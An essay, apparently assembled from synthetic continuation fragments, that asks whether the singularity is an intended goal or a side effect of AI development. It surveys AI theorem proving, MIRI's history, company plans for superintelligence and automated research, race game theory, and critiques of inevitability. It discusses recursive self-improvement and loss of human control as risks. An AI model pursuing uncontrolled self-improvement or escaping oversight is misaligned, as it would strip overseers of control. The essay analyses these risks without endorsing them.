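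AI has its best claim to have passed the individual threshold in proving theorems. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, says he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no person had done before, but the case is weaker because Claude did not work alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

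Alpöge had dreamed of solving the problem since at least 2014 without managing it, and Claude had failed in August when he did not choose its approach. This suggests that their partnership mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because the model may have improved between August and November. Google says its six papers needed no human help beyond the first instruction. The papers would be better evidence of independent ability if outside experts confirmed them.

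The proof does seem to be beyond any one person, at least in breadth. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, after reading an AI-made breakdown of it, wrote that it contains practically all the number theory of the past fifty years, in every branch. Even the share of pure mathematics that von Neumann knew, a third, must be out of reach for one person now.

Some mathematicians reply that this is the wrong kind of achievement. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares it to a helicopter reaching the top of Everest, which would be a triumph for helicopters but have nothing to do with mountaineering. That fairly describes what many people value in mathematics, but a definition of superhuman ability has to include results as well as the pleasure of getting them.

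Klainerman's version of the question is harder to answer. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. His idea transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks that AI can now do what Abel did but has not shown it can do what Galois did. He wrote this before the Riemann proof, and nobody can yet say whether that proof is more like Abel's work or Galois's, because so much code could hide a new concept. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". If Claude supplied the missing entries, it will be difficult to defend the view that AI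 has not shown it can do what Galois did.

Evidence from programming is also mixed. In September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to factor a 270-digit number from an unsolved public code-breaking challenge. Claude adapted old software to run on up to 2,048 idle chips for ten days. Bauschard concedes that this was "engineering muscle" rather than a new method of attack. The work was useful and fast, but a good team of programmers could have done it.

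### Better than everyone together

No one has tested AI against humanity as a whole, and the date Musk forecast for AI to surpass it is still several years away. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had 167 years to prove before Alpöge and Claude wrote their Lean proof between 6 October and 16 November. As Yudkowsky remarked after the announcement, people had for decades named it as the result that would signal dangerously capable AI, so the problem was not picked in hindsight to favour AI.

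This supports the combined threshold, but only on one task and only under the rule that scores people as they are now organised. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that many experts spent little time on the problem because they saw no way to approach it. Ten thousand number theorists who worked on nothing else for ten years might have solved it. A human proof may already exist, because a separate study claiming one appeared on the same day as Alpöge's note.

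The two sides were not separate. Claude's side included a highly trained mathematician, and Claude had learned its number theory from the people it was supposedly competing with. Nuccio's remark about fifty years of work supports two conclusions. A proof that draws on every branch of a subject shows a breadth that no individual has, but it also shows how much mathematicians had already done together. To judge whether AI had surpassed them collectively, someone would have to compare what AI adds in the next decade with what the same mathematicians would have added without it, and they are unlikely ever to work without it again.

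The table gives the state of the evidence in early December 2026.

| Definition | Observable sign | State of the evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth | Growth of output and productivity that itself keeps rising | Not seen | Several years of growth far above 2 per cent and still climbing |
| Failure of prediction | The best forecasters do no better than chance on the coming year | Large surprises in mathematics; no general failure shown | Scores near 0.25 on a broad, repeated set of questions |
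| Machines improving machines | Rounds of AI research that keep getting shorter because AI does the work | AI writes most new code at one company (self-reported); no proof that rounds are shortening for this reason | Repeated speed-ups with chips and staff held constant |
| Better than any one person | AI beats the best human at every intellectual task | Close or crossed for some theorem-proving, with human guidance; not crossed in general | Success without guidance on a wide list of tasks fixed in advance, including learning on the job |
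| Better than everyone together | AI beats the best human organisation anyone can arrange | No test; one famous problem solved that a whole profession had not | A contest against larger and larger groups, with the rules set beforehand |
| Merger with machines | People whose brains connect to AI and who think far better as a result | Not seen | Large, measured gains in people with such implants |

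## The case that the singularity is a goal

Some people have plainly wanted a singularity to happen, beginning with Good, who said human survival depended on the "early" construction of an ultraintelligent machine. By saying "early," he was urging haste as well as making a prediction.

Good had given some of his reasons in 1962. Once machines could design better machines, he expected medicine to make giant strides every month, and he thought the result would be "cheap at the price". He also expected that the end of disease would bring overpopulation and that cheap robots would put people out of work, so the machines would need to give political and economic advice to make up for problems they had caused. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines might meet at a summit and decide to join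 together, which he called a possible route to world government. It is hard to tell how serious he was about the summit.

Good wanted the machine and what it could do for people. He also thought the intelligence explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Nobody can aim at a particular outcome they cannot imagine, so he seems to have accepted the transformation as a consequence of building the machine.

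### The singularitarians

A small movement later set out to bring about the singularity. Mark Plus, a member of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a movement, asked Plus for the word and then defined it "to involve activism", as the Alignment Forum quotes him. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology "and who works to that end". This definition excludes people who think the singularity is inevitable and wait for it.

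Yudkowsky, who was 20 when he published the first version of his principles, treated only a few of them as part of the definition of a singularitarian. One was that the singularity is a natural event, which people would bring about through technology and not magic. Members who privately identified it with a religious apocalypse were to keep quiet about it. Another was that everyone must share the same fate. A person who planned to copy her own mind into a computer first and leave everyone else behind would be trying to cause a singularity but would not be a singularitarian.

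He gave several reasons for wanting the event:

- **Ending suffering.** About 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped to put a permanent stop to death, poverty and cruelty.
- **Survival.** Sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. He feared a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules), and thought that a superintelligence, which could at least have a conscience, should come first.
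- **The futility of delay.** If democracies banned the research, rogue states or terrorists would do it in secret, and many people then alive would die of old age in the meantime.

Yudkowsky concluded that humanity's best chance lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". His case depends mainly on the argument about survival, which assumes that superintelligence is the safer of the two inventions, and he had little evidence for that. He even wrote that a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal everyone could share, because dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age. At least in that period, he valued the singularity for its own sake and not only for its benefits to people.

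### An institute that changed its mind

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called MIRI, describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. An early announcement, preserved in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quotes the institute's description of itself as a charity "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

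This is the clearest evidence that anyone has pursued a singularity and called it that. The institute used Vinge's definition of the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human minds, and expected Good's intelligence explosion to follow.

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute (MIRI) began work in 2001 on Flare, a programming language intended to help create a superhuman AI, and cancelled it in 2003. By then its founder, Yudkowsky, had changed his views. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he assumed that the field's goal was a human-equivalent or superhuman mind, but treated whether such a mind would benefit the world as a separate question. According to MIRI, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a mind with humane values would be a problem.

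The institute's tax filings, quoted in Timelines, show how its mission changed. In 2000 the mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 it included improving the odds that humanity would survive future technology. In 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and the institute would build such a system itself only "as necessary". That January the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became MIRI. Yudkowsky now regards everything he produced up to 2002 as "completely obsolete" and tells readers to forget the word "Singularity". MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

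The institute's history supports the case that the singularity is a goal less strongly than its early slogans do. Its founders mainly wanted to end death and misery, and they stopped wanting the fastest route to superintelligence when they no longer believed it would do that. They also didn't build any of the systems that now worry them. The institute's example shows that people can have the singularity as a goal, but we would need separate evidence to show that the companies training today's models do.

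Some people still call themselves singularitarians, but in a milder sense. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose author has "singularitarian" on his business card, uses the word for a set of views about the possible arrival of AGI.

### What today's developers say they want

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that OpenAI is "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Its more specific plan is to automate its own work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* describes a livestream in autumn 2025 in which Altman set two targets: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that the researcher would itself be an AI, not a human who researches AI.

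In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher planned for 2028 would also be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

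The difference between the two systems is large. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human research staff, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. But high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities. Someone also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The 2028 target is therefore a plan to give AI the part of the work it has so far done least.

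OpenAI gives three main reasons for the plan. Automated research could make advanced intelligence cheap enough to benefit people worldwide. An automated AI researcher could also do safety research, and so help solve the alignment problem. More capable systems could also protect critical infrastructure and defend people against dangerous AI agents.

On recursive self-improvement (RSI), the company adds that these reasons "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Near the end of the same document, however, it calls progress towards "aligned RSI" important for its mission. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI wants AI that improves AI under human control but has not decided how fast this should happen.

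Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and intends to sell nothing else until it has built one. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them. Its founding statement describes building safe superintelligence as the most important technical problem of our time but lists no cures or other benefits.

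Two much larger companies also adopted the word "superintelligence" in 2025. In July, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter proposing to give everyone a superintelligence they could direct towards their own ends. In November, Microsoft AI chief executive Mustafa Suleyman announced a superintelligence team in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wants systems that work for people within set limits, for instance in medicine and clean energy, and rejects the idea of an unlimited, highly autonomous entity.

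Several new companies go further than Meta or Microsoft by making self-improvement their whole business. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Richard Socher and seven other researchers founded Recursive Superintelligence to pursue it. "AI is code. And now, AI can code," Socher told the paper. The company plans to build AI that improves AI and then apply the method to other sciences, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Co-founder Tim Rocktäschel argues that knowledge can grow too fast for people to keep up, an idea he takes from the novelist Stanisław Lem.

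In 2025, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company despite its name, to have AI design the chips that AI runs on. *Ricursive Intelligence*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the company's investors, describes this as speeding up the path to artificial superintelligence. Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, aims to sell self-improving AI to other firms. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) explains that the big laboratories use AI to improve AI in-house, but their terms of service forbid outsiders from using their models this way.

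| Organisation | Event named as the aim | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, early 2000s | A singularity | Ending death and poverty; avoiding a worse invention |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence; automated research by March 2028 | Cheap intelligence; safety research; defence |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Its importance as a technical problem |
| Meta | Superintelligence, for each person | Helping people pursue their own goals |
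| Microsoft | Superintelligence, within limits | Medicine; clean energy |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Superintelligence, through automated research | Scientific discovery |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Superintelligence, through automated chip design | Faster progress in chips and AI |
| Mirendil | Automated research | Solving hard problems; selling the method to others |

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the fullest case that powerful AI could cure diseases. Anthropic also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less. Yudkowsky would have recognised this reasoning in 2000.

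That last reason supports the case less well than the others. Someone who builds a superintelligence to cure cancer wants the machine, at least as a means, but someone who builds it only to stop a careless rival from building it first might prefer that nobody built it.

### Whether superintelligence counts as a singularity

Only the Singularity Institute put the word "singularity" in its statement of purpose. A defender of the other developers can say that they aim to build a very useful machine, and that critics have attributed the goal of a singularity to them.

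The defence fails under Vinge's 1993 definition, because a superintelligence is the kind of entity he meant. A company that sets out to build one is aiming at Vinge's event under another name, just as someone who sets out to climb the world's highest mountain is aiming at Everest. What these companies describe is also close to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

The defence is much stronger under the other definitions. No company on the list wants people's models of the future to fail. OpenAI says it publishes its figures on automated research partly so that the public can understand the "likely future trajectory" of AI, which would be odd if it were trying to make the future unforeseeable. A company can also want the faster economic growth that cheap intelligence should bring without wanting the growth rate to keep rising forever. None of these companies gives surpassing all humans combined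 as its aim, although Recursive hopes to automate discovery altogether, which would come close because progress could then continue without people.

Critics most often have loss of control in mind, and the developers say they don't intend it. Suleyman wants limits on what his systems can do, Safe Superintelligence wants safety to stay ahead of capabilities, and OpenAI makes any decision to proceed depend on whether it can preserve human control. They may be wrong about what they can achieve. If so, they would cause an unintended catastrophe by deliberately bringing about Vinge's singularity.

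### Aims written for investors

A promise of superintelligence is also a way to raise money. Recursive was six months old and had fewer than 30 employees when The Star reported that it had raised more than $650 million. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, a venture capital firm that co-led the investment, puts the company's value at $4.65 billion, or more than $150 million per employee. Investors at that stage were paying mostly for the company's aim. Hamid (2026), in *Mirendil*, explains that his firm, Kleiner Perkins, finds such an aim attractive because whoever automates AI research will have something that can keep improving itself "toward any goal you point it at". Such a system would have a larger possible market than almost any other product.

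OpenAI has a similar incentive. It announced its targets for automated research alongside plans to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing, and a company needs a very large prospect to justify spending that much. Even the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, stated its purpose in an announcement that it had begun accepting tax-deductible donations.

All this is a good reason to discount what developers say about how close they are, but a weaker reason to doubt their aims, because some of them are acting on those aims. In July 2026 Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million contract with Amazon's cloud business to run its automated research system, according to a press release on Amazon's website (2026). That is nearly two-thirds of the $650 million Recursive had raised. The release is also promotional, and an AI company would need computing whatever it was building, but Recursive is committing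 far more money than it would need just to advertise the goal.

OpenAI's targets have dates and rough definitions, so they commit the company to more than a vague promise would. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to them, although the company itself judges whether it has met them. OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, which a cynic could read as advertising how powerful the product will be.

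An aim can also shape a company's work even if its executives adopted it to impress investors. People who join a firm to build self-improving AI will expect to work on it, and investors who paid for it will ask about its progress, so after a few years it may matter little whether the executives were sincere.

### How many people it takes

Launch announcements from a handful of companies don't show what the whole field wants. Most people who work on AI are not at any of these firms, and a researcher who trains a model to spot crop disease may never have thought about superintelligence. Surveys are needed to find out what the wider field wants.

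However, the aim is fairly common among the leading companies. Fortune (2026) describes automating AI research as a major focus of frontier companies and says many of them are pushing towards recursive self-improvement. The Information calls an automated AI researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

Whether a few companies' plans can make the singularity a goal depends on which event the term refers to. Those plans are poor evidence that anyone intends the general upheaval Ulam described. But if one well-funded laboratory is trying to build Good's machine, someone is aiming for the singularity in Good's sense, even if every other researcher is indifferent to it.

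### Building the mechanism

The best reply to all these objections is that some developers are trying to build the loop in Good's argument, AI that improves AI, whatever they call the result. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to make progress in deep learning and so enable "iterative improvements". In its launch announcement, as quoted by The Decoder, Recursive promises superintelligence through AI that "recursively improves itself". Self-improvement is Recursive's chosen means to superintelligence, so it is not a side effect, which by definition is neither an aim nor a means.

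This reply shows that some developers intend recursive self-improvement, but not that they intend an intelligence explosion. An explosion also depends on the returns to research, which no developer can choose. If a laboratory automated all its research and its progress then slowed, it would still have built everything it set out to build.

Some developers still hope for high returns. Socher says in the press release on Amazon's site that the advantage of his company, Recursive, "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. He is counting on gains that feed further gains without human involvement, though steady compounding would fall short of an explosion. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, which could slow each round. By their own accounts, Recursive is aiming at something closer to Good's explosion than OpenAI is, though OpenAI has far more money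 and computing power to cause one.

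## The case that the singularity is a side effect

Much of the technology AI companies depend on came from people who were pursuing other goals. Nvidia developed its graphics chips to draw video games. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. A company that wants to build a superintelligence today would have made much less progress without these chips and the transformer.

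Even if a few laboratories want a singularity, other people's work may bring it about. Researchers might produce it while solving narrower problems, rivals might push one another into it, or thousands of limited systems might add up to it.

### Work on particular problems

The founders of AI divided it into separate problems from the start. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) suggested that ten people study the subject for two months, and listed seven topics: programming computers to do other machines' jobs, language, networks of artificial neurons, the difficulty of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thinking. A researcher could spend a career on any of these without thinking about the rest.

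The proposal only partly supports the side-effect case. Its opening conjecture was that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, so its seven topics belonged to one general project. The four proposers also thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that some existing schemes for this were worth studying. But they wanted machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and wrote nothing about surpassing people.

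Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, called general AI "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most researchers, who worked on specific scientific and engineering problems. They wrote that only a small minority pursued it directly. Both claims, made in the paper's introduction, were their own judgement. Their survey, which 170 of 549 invited experts answered in 2012 and 2013, covered when human-level machines would arrive and what would follow, but not whether the experts were trying to build one.

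Researchers also had a reason to sound modest. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) writes in a report on the field's future that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much. Before deep learning succeeded, many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Some of them may have hoped to build a thinking machine but chosen not to say so.

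Three more recent surveys give figures. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked researchers to choose their goals from a list. AAAI asked its community what the field should prioritize. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers who had published AI papers for their greatest worry, and the answers are only indirect evidence of what they think they are building.

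| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Højer and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | 303 researchers in several fields, mostly academics | 72.5% aim to add to scientific knowledge, 58.1% to create useful technology, 16.2% to create intelligent technology |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 people, 67% in academia and 19% in corporate research | 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits before the direct pursuit of AGI; 23% put AGI first |
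| O’Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, 77% in universities or research organisations | 3% are most worried about existential risk, 10.6% about malicious use |

The 16.2 per cent is about 49 people. Højer and colleagues think even this may be too high, because a survey about intelligence attracts people who are interested in it. But their respondents included linguists and neuroscientists, who might not build AI anyway, and only 59 people from industry. The share could be much higher at the companies that train the largest models.

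The AAAI result is harder to interpret, because someone who badly wants AGI but only if it is safe could be among the 77 per cent. Respondents also chose which topics to answer, and only about 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, for example, so the AGI figures probably describe well under 475 people. In the same survey, 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, a result that O'Donovan and colleagues quote and that bears more directly on side effects. If they are wrong, a researcher who shares their opinion could build an AGI without trying to, by scaling up a model to make a better product.

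The singularity could be a side effect because abilities carry over from one task to another. A program that predicts the next word of any text does better if it has learned grammar, facts and some arithmetic, so a developer who trains it only to predict gets some of each.

There is also evidence that the wider field aims at general intelligence. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that a widespread emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to explain what their work is for, and recommends pursuing several specific goals instead. It is a position paper, not a survey, but there would be little point in writing it if hardly anyone had the goal. It also notes that researchers disagree about what AGI is, so some who say they are pursuing it may only want a more versatile program.

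Ordinary research explains much of how AI reached its present level. It is a less convincing explanation for any remaining progress toward the singularity, now that several leading companies say they want superintelligence.

### Two rivals who would both rather wait

Competition could produce a singularity even if everyone involved would prefer to avoid it. Vinge argued in 1993 that the economic, military or "even artistic" advantage of each advance in automation is so great that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competitors would favour the more dangerous version.

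A simple game with invented numbers illustrates Vinge's argument, which he made without mathematics. Two firms or states share a market worth 10. Each can hold back from automating AI research or race to do it. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. But if either races, both also suffer some harm, perhaps from an accident or a loss of control.

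| Harm to each if anyone races | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 each | 6 for the racer, −2 for the other | 2 each |
| 8 | 5 each | 1 for the racer, −7 for the other | −3 each |

Suppose the harm is 3. If its rival waits, a firm gets 6 by racing and 5 by waiting. If its rival races, the firm gets 2 by racing and −2 by waiting. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both firms race and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm chose the outcome, because each could choose only its own move.

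Vinge made the bolder claim that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of the result. We can test this by raising the harm to 8. A firm whose rival holds back now gets only 1 by racing, so it prefers to hold back too and get 5. If the rival races, the firm still does better by racing, since −3 is better than −7. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both firms hold back and one where both race. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

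Let p be the probability that the rival will race, and D the harm. Racing always brings a firm 4 more of the market than waiting would. It adds to the harm only if the rival would have held back, which has a probability of 1 − p. Racing therefore pays when 4 is greater than D·(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 4/D.

If D is 8, a firm should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. The threshold rises to 90 per cent if D is 40 and 99 per cent if D is 400. Greater fear makes racing harder to justify, which is the opposite of what Vinge's claim suggests. He is right only if each side is almost certain that the other will race. If a firm is completely certain of this, the harm no longer affects its decision, because waiting would not prevent it.

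His case is stronger when there are more competitors. Suppose a firm has ten rivals, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is only about 35 per cent, and the firm adds harm by racing only if they all do. If the harm is 8 and racing still brings a gain of 4, the expected extra harm from racing is 2.8, so the firm should race. With only one such rival, the expected extra harm would be 7.2, and the firm should wait.

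The harm may also come in small amounts. If automating AI research takes ten steps and each does a harm of 3, firms that decide one step at a time face the prisoner's dilemma ten times. They may take every step, even though they would have refused all ten together, with a total harm of 30. This is close to Vinge's point, which was about the advantage of every advance in automation, not only the last.

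Even so, competition supports the side-effect case better for a runaway acceleration than for the arrival of a superhuman machine. A firm racing to automate AI research does so intentionally, to win the market, and if it builds Good's ultraintelligent machine for the same reason, that machine is not a side effect either. But neither the firm nor its rival wants the speed and danger that their race creates.

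### Services that add up

In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described how AI might surpass people without anyone building a single mind with its own goals. He argued that advanced AI could instead be a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program.

Some of these tasks are part of AI research. One service might suggest designs for a new model, another write the code, and a third look for errors. The resulting model then improves the services, so the collection gets better at AI research, although no system in it rewrites itself or tries to become more intelligent.

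No supplier has to want this result or even notice it. Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that each take a person ten hours, and ten companies each sell a service that does one of them almost instantly. The first service shortens the project from 100 hours to 90, which makes research about 11 per cent faster. The ninth shortens it from 20 hours to 10, which doubles the speed. The ninth company has done no more than the first, and it may not know how many of the other tasks are already automated.

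Vinge expected something similar from tools that extend human intelligence. He wrote that this work was going on "very naturally", mostly without its developers recognising what it was. One example was an interface that would let people use a computer network without sitting in one place, which companies were already developing because it was obviously profitable. He thought the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did. He said the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity if administrators had not helped one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

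The side-effect account fits the combined threshold especially well, because that threshold counts all AI systems together. Suppose there were an agreed measure of humanity's intellectual output, and that fifteen companies' systems each produced 7 per cent as much. Together they would produce 105 per cent, even though each company could truthfully say that it had never tried to surpass humanity and that its own systems came nowhere near doing so.

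No single company could prevent it for long, either. If one shut down, the total would fall to 98 per cent, and a little growth at the other fourteen would take it past 100 again. A government could limit the total, or the companies could agree to limit it, but someone would first have to measure it, and each company knows only its own contribution. By contrast, a single machine that outperforms every individual person has a developer who can test it and decide whether to continue.

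On most tasks, abilities do not add up this simply. Services that each do one part of a job achieve little until someone connects them, and anyone who connects all the parts of AI research is probably trying to automate it, as OpenAI is with its planned automated researcher. The route also depends on the market staying divided. If one company's systems produced 95 of the 105 per cent, that company would largely control the total.

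Drexler's picture therefore makes the most sense if the connections also come about piecemeal. A company might link a coding service to a testing service to save time, and its customers might then link both to something else. Most parts of AI research could end up connected before anyone had a plan for the whole.

### Whether nobody could have stopped it

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, "it will". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object to this kind of certainty and point out that it has a long history. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration, starting from the growth of coal mining and extending it to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

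Fisher and Severini separate people who think a transformation by AI is likely from those who think it is certain. They argue that anyone who is certain must be sure that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that history follows much the same pattern over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. If each of these claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be about 51 per cent, which is high for an event of this size but far from certain.

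They also criticise how technology executives write about the future. In 2021 Altman called the coming progress "unstoppable". Suleyman's 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, as they read it, treats technology almost as a being with its own fate. Such language leaves out the people who approve the budgets, order the chips and decide when to release a model. The heads of AI companies are among those people, so when they say that nobody can stop AI, they are partly predicting their own behaviour.

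The prediction can also help make itself true. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. In the game with a harm of 8, each firm races if it is convinced the other will race and waits if it is convinced the other will wait, so whichever belief they share comes true.

Vinge allowed more room for choice than his most quoted lines suggest. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and that people could influence how the singularity began, though, as with starting an avalanche, it might not be clear which push was the right one.

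Rivals have sometimes held back. In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing defences against nuclear missiles. Each would have liked to be the only one with a working shield, but a shield on either side gave the other a reason to build more missiles. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, and two years later they reduced the limit to one. Each used satellites to check that the other was complying. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

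This disproves the claim that competitors always take any advantage they can get, but the conditions for an agreement were unusually good. Only two parties were involved, and radars and missile launchers are large and hard to hide. Both governments also had doubts about whether the defences would work, so they gave up less than an AI company might think it would by holding back. AI has more competitors, and satellites can't photograph an improved algorithm. Large data centres are easier to see, so an agreement to limit them would be more practical than one to limit research.

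The criticism of inevitability does not show that a singularity would be anyone's goal. Exhaust fumes are a side effect of driving, even though governments have greatly reduced them. Likewise, a singularity that people could have prevented could still be a side effect of what they were trying to do. If the criticism is right, though, developers could not excuse themselves by saying that their decisions made no difference.

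### No event at all

The goal and side-effect cases both assume that a singularity will happen. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will probably change the world as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but over decades, and with people still in control.

The argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Researchers first find a new method, then companies turn it into products, and then other organisations have to learn to use them. The last stage is often the slowest. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to replace the steam engine, rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, courts and banks may be slower still to adopt AI, because mistakes there can cause serious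 harm and the law requires caution.

O'Donovan and colleagues think most AI researchers see the technology in much the same way. Besides malicious use, their respondents often named misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent) as their greatest worry, while 4 per cent named alignment and control. Most of these worries concern how people will use AI rather than a superintelligence.

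The survey supports that conclusion less firmly than its authors suggest. Respondents could name only one worry, so a researcher who thought superintelligence likely but fraud more urgent would not be counted in the 3 per cent. About 4 per cent of the roughly 99,500 authors invited gave usable answers. The answers date from the summer of 2024, more than two years before the Riemann proof.

The proof is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI may advance quickly in the laboratory while the economy changes slowly. The growth figures for 2026 also fit that view. Their argument works well against a singularity in Ulam's sense, because daily life cannot change faster than people and institutions adopt new tools.

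Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about delays works less well against AI that improves AI. An AI company that uses its own models for research is both the inventor and the customer. It doesn't need a regulator's approval to let a model write its code, and it can start using a better model within days. Most of the delays they describe arise outside such a company, so they would do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside one. The delays would matter more once the company needed new chips or power stations, or wanted the rest of the world to use what it had built.

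## How to tell an intended result from a foreseen one

An AI company may expect a singularity without wanting one, or want one only for what it would bring. "Goal" and "side effect" are too coarse to separate these cases, so it helps to have four descriptions:

- Someone aims at the result for its own sake, as Yudkowsky did when he wrote that even a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be worth creating.
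- Someone uses the result as a means, as a company does if it builds a superintelligence in order to cure cancer.
- Someone foresees the result and accepts it without needing it, as a firm in a race may accept the danger that racing creates.
- Someone causes the result without foreseeing it, like a researcher who enlarges a model to make a better product and ends up with an AGI.

People intend the results they aim at or use as means. Results they merely accept, or never foresaw, are side effects. Means and accepted results are hard to tell apart because in both cases the person expects the result and goes ahead anyway. Companies' own accounts of their motives are weak evidence, since promising superintelligence attracts investors and denying that goal calms regulators. Their conduct is better evidence if we know what to look for.

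### Bratman's two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman worked out how to tell an intended result from a foreseen one in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He imagines two pilots at war with a country called Enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it so that Enemy's frightened population will give up. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. Both pilots expect the children to die, and both missions would weaken Enemy equally. Bratman explains, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, that he is mainly interested in the psychology of the two men and not in which of them acts wrongly.

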